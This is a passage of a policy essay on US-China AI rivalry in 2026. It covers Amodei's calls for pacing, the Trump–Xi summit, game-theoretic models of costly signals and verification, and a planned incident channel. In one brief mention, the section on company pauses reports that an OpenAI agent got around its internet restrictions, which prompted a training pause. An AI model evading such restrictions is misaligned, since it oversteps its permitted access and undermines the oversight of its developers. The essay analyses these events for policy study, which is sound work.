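Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci suggests talking about what both sides could lose. He accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks putting them first makes agreement harder, even among Western governments.

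### Trump's slogan and Xi's formula

Amodei's promise to protect the American lead did not persuade Trump. On 14 September Trump wrote that opposition to AI and data centres was a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, he then wrote that people were complaining about data centres only because America was so far ahead, and warned them not to "kill the Golden Goose". The week before, Senator Ted Cruz had said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones if there were going to be any.

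Trump attacked Amodei personally, but NDTV notes that the two agree on keeping China from catching up. That goal already had support in Washington. Amodei had also proposed a slowdown, which might have reassured Beijing, but Trump rejected it. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that only the part of the proposal that threatened China was likely to become policy.

This probably confirmed Beijing's expectations more than it changed them. Trump had favoured rapid development since returning to office, and the slogan came with no new budget or control. On 24 September, before talks with Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). If he meant it, he did not expect China to propose limits, and he was telling Beijing not to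 expect any from Washington.

Xi said at the welcoming ceremony that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that he then told Trump they should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. An American official told the L.A. Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. If other officials agreed, the remarks may have raised Washington's estimate of how seriously Beijing takes the danger.

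The words "human control" were less informative about what Beijing would do, because Xi had used almost the same words in July and they set no limit on how capable a system may be. Trump could agree that humans should control AI, and Xi could leave development where it was, without either expecting the other to slow down. The two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and proposed a channel for reporting incidents, but The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that old disputes over trade and Taiwan remained.

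NDTV reports that by mid-September the Trump administration had kept the main export controls but had not cracked down hard on chip smuggling in Southeast Asia or imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for distillation. China could respond to new controls by withholding rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Washington might therefore avoid new controls even if it had become more afraid of Chinese AI, so their absence does not prove that its beliefs stayed the same.

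### What had changed by December

The clearest changes after September came from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive set out principles for legislation and the steps the company had already taken. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better. For its first 14 days, a new model that advances the frontier may be used in research on future models only for safety work.

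Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had triggered the training delay. The Hugging Face breach may still have contributed, since he had cited it in September as a reason for slowing down.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimated that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months. The delay was 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead, so Anthropic could accept it without trusting China to do anything. Its greater risk was losing ground to American competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

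Amodei asked Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that critics thought this was too weak, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Neither proposal was law when Amodei published his essay, so Beijing could not yet count on either to restrain American companies.

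Amodei again rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He conceded that a leading company speeds up the whole field, though he thinks it also gives others a stronger reason to copy its safety practices. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this trade-off is bad if even the best of those practices are inadequate, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

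The second essay welcomed the planned incident hotline with China and again called for international coordination on safety. It also called for "holding the line on export controls", so Chinese officials who had objected to that combination in September had the same reason to object in November.

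## Showing restraint through costly signals

By late 2026 Washington and Beijing had each heard the other talk about AI safety, but a government that means to race can say the same things. An action is more convincing than talk if a state that means to hold back gives up less by taking it than a state that means to race would.

Even a very expensive step may be no evidence that a rival intends to hold back. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in three chance that its rival intends to do so. If 80 per cent of rivals that intend to hold back would take a certain step, but only 20 per cent of those that intend to race would, seeing the step should raise the government's estimate to two in three. If 80 per cent of both kinds would take it, the estimate should stay at one in three, however expensive the step was.

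### Kydd's theory of reassurance

Andrew Kydd, who modelled the spiral in 1997, later asked how two frightened states could escape it. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) develops this as a two-round game in which each state chooses whether to hold back, sees what the other did, and then chooses again.

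*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version with simple payoffs. A security seeker gets 2 if both states hold back (R), 1 if it exploits a rival that holds back (T), 0 if neither holds back (P) and −1 if it is exploited (S). For a greedy state, T is 2 and R is 1. In the first round, these payoffs are multiplied by a number representing the stakes. Both kinds of state lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only a greedy state gives up something it wants by not exploiting a rival that holds back.

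Suppose each state believes there is a one in three chance that the other is a security seeker. This is below the trust threshold of one half, so without new evidence even security seekers would race in the second round. The table, calculated from these payoffs, shows the expected payoff for each kind of state over both rounds. It assumes that security seekers hold back and greedy states race in the first round, and that each state infers the other's type from what it did.

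| Stakes in the first round | Security seeker restrains | Security seeker races | Greedy state restrains | Greedy state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the stakes are 0.2, a greedy state does better by pretending to be a security seeker. It gives up very little in the first round and exploits its rival in the second, when more is at stake. When the stakes are 3, a security seeker has a two in three chance of losing 3, so it can't risk holding back. The two kinds of state act differently only in the middle row. There, a security seeker holds back because it can survive the 1 it will probably lose, while a greedy state takes the chance to exploit its rival.

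If t is the initial level of trust, and t is below one half, the first-round stakes have to be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). This range exists however little the two states trust each other, as Kydd stresses, but it narrows quickly as t falls.

| Initial trust | Stakes that separate the two kinds |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 to 2 |
| 20% | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 to 0.0204 |

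At 10 per cent trust, the first step has to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of what is at stake later, and both governments have to value it that precisely. Two very suspicious states could easily miss the range even if they knew the theory.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money. As Kydd predicts, two security seekers paired together were most likely to both end up holding back when the first-round stakes were moderate. When the stakes were 0.2, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who held back in the first round were security seekers, compared with nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were 2.

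But reassurance worked much less often than the theory predicts. Even at the best level of stakes, only slightly more than 40 per cent of pairs of security seekers held back together in the second round. When initial trust was one in three, such pairs failed 60 to 80 per cent of the time at moderate stakes. Many players were suspicious enough to hurt their own earnings. In one high-trust condition, holding back in the first round earned a security seeker an average of $0.91 and racing only $0.65, yet many still raced.

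Kydd applies his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who took a series of costly, often unilateral steps to withdraw from Europe. A leader planning to expand would have had little reason to withdraw, so even suspicious Western observers eventually believed him.

### Building AI and using it

A state close to a decisive advantage has a harder task than Gorbachev, because it has to reassure its rival about how it will act once nobody can stop it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even when AI would make it easy to do so. This definition covers how a state uses AI, not whether it develops it, so a state could race to ASI and still promise restraint in this sense.

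Their main worry is the preventive attack described earlier. A rival that fears domination is mainly afraid of how the leader would use its AI, while one that fears loss of control is afraid of the development itself, because the leader can't keep a promise about use if it can't control its system. Chinese officials seem to have both fears. Leia Wang's account of how Beijing sees American calls for a slowdown suggests the first, and Xi's warning about loss of control suggests the second.

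In the small model used earlier, a promise about how ASI will be used changes L, the payoff from losing. When Beijing put the chance of catastrophe if someone builds ASI at 20 per cent and thought losing would be three times as bad as winning is good, its trust threshold was 62 per cent. If Beijing fully believed that losing would leave it no worse off than today, the threshold would fall to 29 per cent, with the chance of catastrophe unchanged.

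### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest consider four ways of making a promise about use believable.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | Possible form in AI | Patell and Guest's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Public pledges, or more power for Congress over first strikes | Useful, but probably not enough alone |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money and staff for making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | Poorly suited |
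| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for the same work | The same weakness |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips held in another country | Among the more promising, but hard to arrange |

In this model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose a preventive war would reduce each side's payoff by 20, and dominating the rival would add 100 to an aggressive leader's payoff and nothing to a restrained leader's.

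Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive leader has more to gain from preventing an attack than a restrained one does. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to prevent an attack, but an aggressive one would accept up to 120 because it would also get the chance to dominate. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive leader would therefore deter a restrained one too. Instalment costs fail in the same way. Kydd's signals can work because a greedy state gives up an immediate gain by holding back, while here an aggressive leader only has to wait.

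Tying hands works if the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the 100 that an aggressive leader could gain. The rival still does not learn which kind of leader it faces, but it does not need to, because both kinds would keep the promise. Making the penalty that large is difficult. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit, and other countries may be too weak to punish the United States once it has won.

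Patell and Guest suggest several ways of raising the penalty. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, and the government could publish changes to it. Congress could demand a say before any first strike. It would have to word the law carefully, because an earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might meet neither condition. Some of these reforms could also alarm a rival, who might infer that the United States already had new weapons to regulate.

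The United States could signal restraint through reducible costs, which do not depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. For this to work, the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than domination. The United States might also use its new power to take them back, though having to attack the host and the rival at the same time would make this harder. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

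They also discuss what they call a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of attack altogether. For example, a weapon might work only after an enemy had struck first, or an AI system might refuse to help attack another country. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know that no other, secret system existed. Even a model that kept to its rules might help invent a technology that people could use for an attack, or help build a successor without the rules.

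### When intentions or power change

Even a sincere promise may not last. One reason is that leaders change, and so do their aims, perhaps most of all when they come close to absolute power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If a rival would lose 200 by being dominated and 20 by going to war, it should attack once it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of being dominated, and it might do so even if it fully trusted the current president. A penalty larger than anything a later president could gain would solve this problem, but a second problem, the power shift, makes such a penalty hard to find. If AI makes a country vastly richer, a deposit that looks enormous today may be too small to deter it later.

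A rival is easier to reassure when it is less certain that it will be dominated. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate. The overall chance of domination is 15 per cent, which is enough to justify an attack. If a few modest measures reduced the chance that the United States would use its advantage to dominate to 30 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 9 per cent and the rival would do better to wait. This is why Patell and Guest favour combining several weak measures. The measures may not need to last for ever if the rival expects to catch up eventually.

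### Company pauses as signals

In the clearest acts of restraint in 2026, companies paused or delayed development. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause after an agent got around its internet restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Anthropic later delayed training by six weeks.

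A foreign government would learn little about American intentions from OpenAI's pauses. Even a company that intends to win has reason to stop when it cannot control its own agents, so a company would have paused whether or not it was willing to hold back. Like the Hugging Face breach, the pauses are better evidence of danger than of intentions.

Anthropic's delay is more informative about the company, since Anthropic says no incident caused it. But the United States risked very little, because other American companies could keep training.

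Even a national pause of six weeks might be too short to be convincing. Suppose the United States wanted to show that it would join a one-year halt, and the stakes were proportional to the length of the pause. In the game above, a six-week pause would then have stakes of 0.12, and it would separate security seekers from greedy states only if initial trust was between about 5.2 and 5.8 per cent. Above that range, greedy states would sometimes pause too, and below it, security seekers would not risk pausing.

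Companies may also find it easier to frighten a foreign government than to reassure it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. If Beijing thinks Washington could take over a company's systems, it should also expect that Washington could override the company's promises. A pause that the US government imposed on every American company would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

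### "We will if you will"

A government can avoid the risk of holding back alone by promising to stop only if its rival does. But because this promise carries no risk, it is weak evidence that the government intends to stop. A greedy state could make the same offer because it hoped to cheat later, or because it expected a refusal and wanted to blame the other side.

Conditional pledges are more useful for sustaining restraint than for revealing motives. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) has players repeat Baliga and Sjöström's game of hidden costs. Each player holds back until the other arms, then arms too. Both are still tempted to arm for fear of being left behind, but each now also fears starting an avoidable race. This second fear can restrain even aggressive states, and Balsgaard suggests it as one reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons.

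States that would never arm keep fear from spreading in the single-round game, but in Balsgaard's model a larger share of them makes cooperation less likely, because an aggressor is less likely to face a response. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 10 by racing if its rival never responded and lose 15 if the rival did. It would race if it thought the chance of no response was above 60 per cent. A government that promised to hold back whatever China did could therefore make racing more attractive to an aggressive China.

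Any response also has to come in time. OpenAI's rule on competitors' high-risk releases is a conditional pledge, but the company would act only after such a release. If the rival's lead was already decisive by then, the threat would not deter anyone. A state can combine unilateral and conditional restraint by taking a limited step alone and offering a larger one if its rival reciprocates, which closely follows the two rounds of Kydd's game.

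### When a pause helps the laggard catch up

Critics of a pause object that a laggard will use the time to catch up. How much it catches up depends on how fast it advances without the leader's help. If a leader that is nine months ahead pauses for three, it keeps a six-month lead if the laggard moves at the leader's usual speed. If the laggard moves at half that speed once it has no new American models to learn from, the lead will be seven and a half months. Pausing only releases while training continues would not shrink the leader's lead, but it would also show less restraint.

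The leader loses more ground by pausing publicly than by pausing secretly only if the publicity changes what the laggard does. A laggard already racing as fast as it can will gain the same ground either way. One with money or computing power to spare may speed up when it sees a chance to win, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion case. A frightened laggard might slow down instead, but only if it sees the pause and believes it is real.

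The objection is therefore strongest when the pause is long compared with the lead, the laggard can advance without copying the leader, and the laggard wants to win more than it fears an accident. It is weaker when the leader can resume quickly and can use inspections to notice in time that the laggard is gaining. But the leader cannot remove the risk entirely without making the pause less convincing, because a state that meant to race could also safely pause if no rival could gain from it.

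## Verification and agreements

Even when both governments agree to hold back, neither can see everything the other does. Verification means using inspections, satellites or other sources to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. What verification has to achieve depends on the game the governments are playing.

In a stag hunt, a state will hold back if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, so verification only has to raise that perceived likelihood above the threshold, p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state has no reason to hold back even if it fully trusts its rival to do so. Inspectors must therefore catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond, and the response must leave the cheating state worse off than if it had complied.

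### What an inspection can do

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is holding back. Its trust threshold is 44 per cent, the figure derived earlier for a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The United States sends inspectors who detect hidden racing 80 per cent of the time and never make false accusations.

Out of 100 such cases, China is holding back in 40 and racing in 60. The inspectors give a clean report in all 40 cases where China is holding back, and also in 12 of the 60 where it is racing, because they miss the racing. China is therefore holding back in 40 of the 52 cases with a clean report. A clean report raises trust from 40 to 77 per cent, so the United States should hold back too.

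In the other 48 cases the inspectors find racing and trust falls to zero, so average trust across all 100 cases is still 40 per cent. Inspections help a state prove that it is holding back. A frightened state might therefore welcome inspectors, while a committed racer would rather keep them out. China needs similar evidence about the United States, and each government needs to know that the other has seen the evidence.

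The table shows the share of hidden racing that inspectors must catch for one clean report to be enough. That share depends on the threshold and on how much trust there is at the start.

| Trust threshold | Trust starts at 40% | Trust starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 15% | 68% |
| 62% | 59% | 85% |
| 90% | 93% | 97% |

False accusations make restraint harder to sustain. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10 per cent of the time and visit two honest states, there is a 19 per cent chance that they accuse at least one and restart the race.

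Inspectors who stay can also lower the threshold. Suppose they have an 80 per cent chance of catching a rival's racing early enough for a state that held back to resume at no disadvantage. That state then usually gets P instead of S if its rival races, so misplaced trust does it much less harm. In this example the threshold falls from 44 to 14 per cent, so a government with 40 per cent trust could hold back without waiting for a first report.

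In a prisoner's dilemma with the RAND payoffs used earlier (T = 7, R = 6, P = 5), each side gets 6 if both show restraint. A side that cheats gets 7 if nobody notices in time, and 5 if the other side catches it and races too. Cheating therefore stops being the better choice only if inspectors catch at least half of all violations in time.

### How imperfect verification can be

Katzke and Futerman think that people who demand near-perfect verification of a ban on ASI projects are assuming a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that in a trust dilemma, verification mainly has to create some initial trust, which then grows as each side sees the other comply.

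The table supports them when the threshold is 44 per cent and trust is only slightly lower. When the threshold is 90 per cent, as in their own example of a United States on the verge of building ASI, inspectors have to catch nearly all hidden racing, so the table does not support them.

Katzke and Futerman propose combining whistleblowers, outside auditors, controls built into AI chips, and satellites that watch for large data centres. Three methods that each catch half of all cheating would together catch 87.5 per cent of it if they failed independently. They would catch less if one well-hidden site could defeat all three. Katzke and Futerman also accept that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to build ASI with much less computing power.

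### Transparency and security

An inspector who can confirm that a building contains no ASI project may also learn what else is in it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough for each state to trust that its rival is complying, but if they also reveal secrets that threaten a state's security, that state may prefer to pay for an arms race.

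The lost secrets can also raise a country's trust threshold. Suppose its trust starts at 20 per cent and a clean report from the inspectors described above raises it to 56 per cent. That is enough for the country to hold back if its threshold is 44 per cent. But if the inspections reveal so much about its defences that it comes to think losing the race would be three times as bad as winning would be good, its threshold rises to 62 per cent and it races despite the clean report.

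In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace the trade-off to two features of a technology with both military and civilian uses. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish the two uses, because inspectors need more access when the uses look alike. The second is how widely the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy, because inspectors will see more that the country wants to hide when integration is high. Agreements are most likely when the uses are easy to distinguish and integration is low.

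| | Can inspectors distinguish military from civilian use? | Integration | Prospects for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Hardly | High | Poor |
| ASI development, according to Katzke and Futerman | Mostly | Low until someone builds it | Good |
| Frontier models on the way to ASI | Hardly | Already high | Weaker than for ASI alone |

Katzke and Futerman consider ASI development well suited to a verifiable agreement because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody yet depends on ASI. States could also protect some secrets by keeping the chips that train frontier models separate from those that run military AI.

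The last row of the table is a reason to doubt this. Katzke and Futerman would apply controls to projects that develop frontier general-purpose systems, which companies already sell to businesses and governments. A training run for next year's commercial model may look the same as a step towards ASI. The US government also treats its leading developers as part of its defences. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called them "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Inspectors in those companies' data centres would therefore see things that the government wants to keep secret.

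### Why an agreement may have a time limit

An agreement that works at first can fail later even if nobody breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind.

If the follower cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because, in the model, 81 per cent of its progress at first comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes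 on, although the visible gap stays the same.

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3.2 if it cheats while the other side complies (T), 2.5 if both comply (R), 1 if both develop (P) and 0.6 if it complies while the other side cheats (S). A country that cheats gets T if it succeeds, but only P if the other side finds out in time and resumes development. Complying is therefore the better choice once monitoring has at least a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. At that minimum, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

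Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the prices Gan assumes, the fastest monitoring they will pay for takes 6.9 months to reach a 32 per cent chance of detection. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, and from then on the agreement cannot be both effective and worth its cost. Other assumptions give very different dates.

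| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never works |

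The baseline follower does only as much research of its own as it would with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Astral Codex Ten estimated that China had about a tenth of America's computing power. If China used its computing power as efficiently as the United States, Gan's figures imply that the agreement would stop working between months 2.5 and 8.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan notes that no evidence guides the values the model puts on survival and strategic control. The dates also depend heavily on the assumed danger. The baseline payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario that supplies the model's technical assumptions implies 80 per cent. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to resume development is not credible until after 6.1 months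 of safety research. The agreement can then work until month 10.4.

Gan's game becomes a stag hunt if the chance of catastrophe when only one country races is raised from the baseline 20 per cent to 35 per cent. T would then fall to 2.45, just below R, and S to 0.45. Neither country would want to cheat on a partner that complied, so monitoring would not have to deter cheating. But it would still have to provide a great deal of reassurance, because each country would need to be at least 92 per cent confident that the other would comply.

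Growing computing power weakens verification in a stag hunt too, though less abruptly. In the earlier example, the inspectors' warnings lowered the threshold from 44 to 14 per cent. If they needed 12 months to have an 80 per cent chance of catching a rival in time, then working at the same rate for only 5.7 months would cut that chance to 54 per cent and raise the threshold to 27 per cent. Two governments that had built up trust during the first two years could still continue.

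### When restraint can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows when restraint can last without a treaty. In its model, described earlier, two companies can either race or keep pace with safety research (pacing). Getting ahead of safety research risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Unless that happens, a company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

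Suppose that racing raises a company's profits by 20 per cent a year, that a racing rival lowers them by 10 per cent, and that safety research moves at half the top speed. Each company's profits then grow by an extra 5 per cent a year if both race rather than pace. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 per cent, both companies prefer racing together, as in a deadlock. A company that paces against a rival that always races gives up 10 per cent a year in growth. If the risk is above 10 per cent, pacing is worth the lost growth, as in harmony. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both companies prefer to pace, but each would race against a rival that always races, as in a stag hunt.

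The last column of the table shows how long companies can hide their progress before pacing breaks down, if they discount future profits by 30 per cent a year.

| Yearly risk once AI outruns safety research | Equilibria if progress is visible at once | Longest delay that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 7% | Racing or pacing | 2.0 years |
| 9% | Racing or pacing | 6.1 years |
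| 12% | Pacing | Any |

The figures come from applying Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to invented numbers, so only the pattern matters. In the middle rows, the threat of a renewed race sustains pacing, and pacing can withstand a longer delay when the danger is greater.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and impatience makes it harder. But at intermediate risk, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as a racing company.

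In Gan's game, great danger can make the threat to resume racing not credible without removing the temptation to cheat, because a cheat still hopes to win control of the future. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheat can gain only higher profits until disaster strikes, so enough danger removes the temptation too, and no threat is necessary. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. That is more plausible if governments see AI mainly as a source of growth than if they expect the winner to dominate the loser.

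### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have not agreed to anything like the inspections in these models. Their teams discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

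The United States and China announced their AI talks under different names, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but Beijing kept its own. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two sides agreed to discuss limits on ASI.

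In a speech shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

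It is unclear whether the talks due by November took place. Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, and Bessent afterwards described their understanding on military decisions. But neither The Straits Times nor Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a formal session of the dialogue or a working channel.

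### What a channel can change

An incident channel could change a government's view of what caused an incident. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing sees an even chance that Washington ordered it. If Washington would send a prompt warning after 80 per cent of accidents, but after only 20 per cent of attacks, to disguise them, a warning should cut Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent. The warning would be much less informative if Beijing thought an attacker would nearly always send one too.

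Reports of accidents could also change how dangerous both governments believe AI is. If each government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 15 to 20 per cent, the trust threshold would fall from 63 to 44 per cent. Two governments with 50 per cent trust in each other could then hold back without trusting each other any more than before. Each would also know that the other had seen the same evidence.

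The channel would reveal much less about whether the rival is racing. Even a committed racer wants to avoid a war over an accident, so it has good reason to join. A government that reported embarrassing failures it could have hidden would give somewhat better evidence of good faith. But its report might also reveal a powerful new capability, and the rival might speed up in response.

### The most available, or a first step

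Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. VOA reports that he told a panel the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries can therefore hope to win, and an incident channel does not require either to slow down. American policy in November fits this view. The Straits Times reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips and rented computing power on 16 November, days before Trump met Xi.

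Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, told VOA that she did not expect a breakthrough in November but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. A working channel would require some of the same arrangements as a treaty. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. He expects the channel's survival to depend partly on how well it protects sensitive information, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

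McGuire's view is the better guide to what the two governments would accept in late 2026, since neither had publicly offered to limit its own development. Sisson's could still prove right, because a serious accident could change what they would accept, and they could negotiate faster if they already had trained staff and agreed definitions. The channel will reveal little about hidden progress if it covers only systems already in use. Including accidents with unreleased models would give each government some evidence of what the other is building before it is finished.
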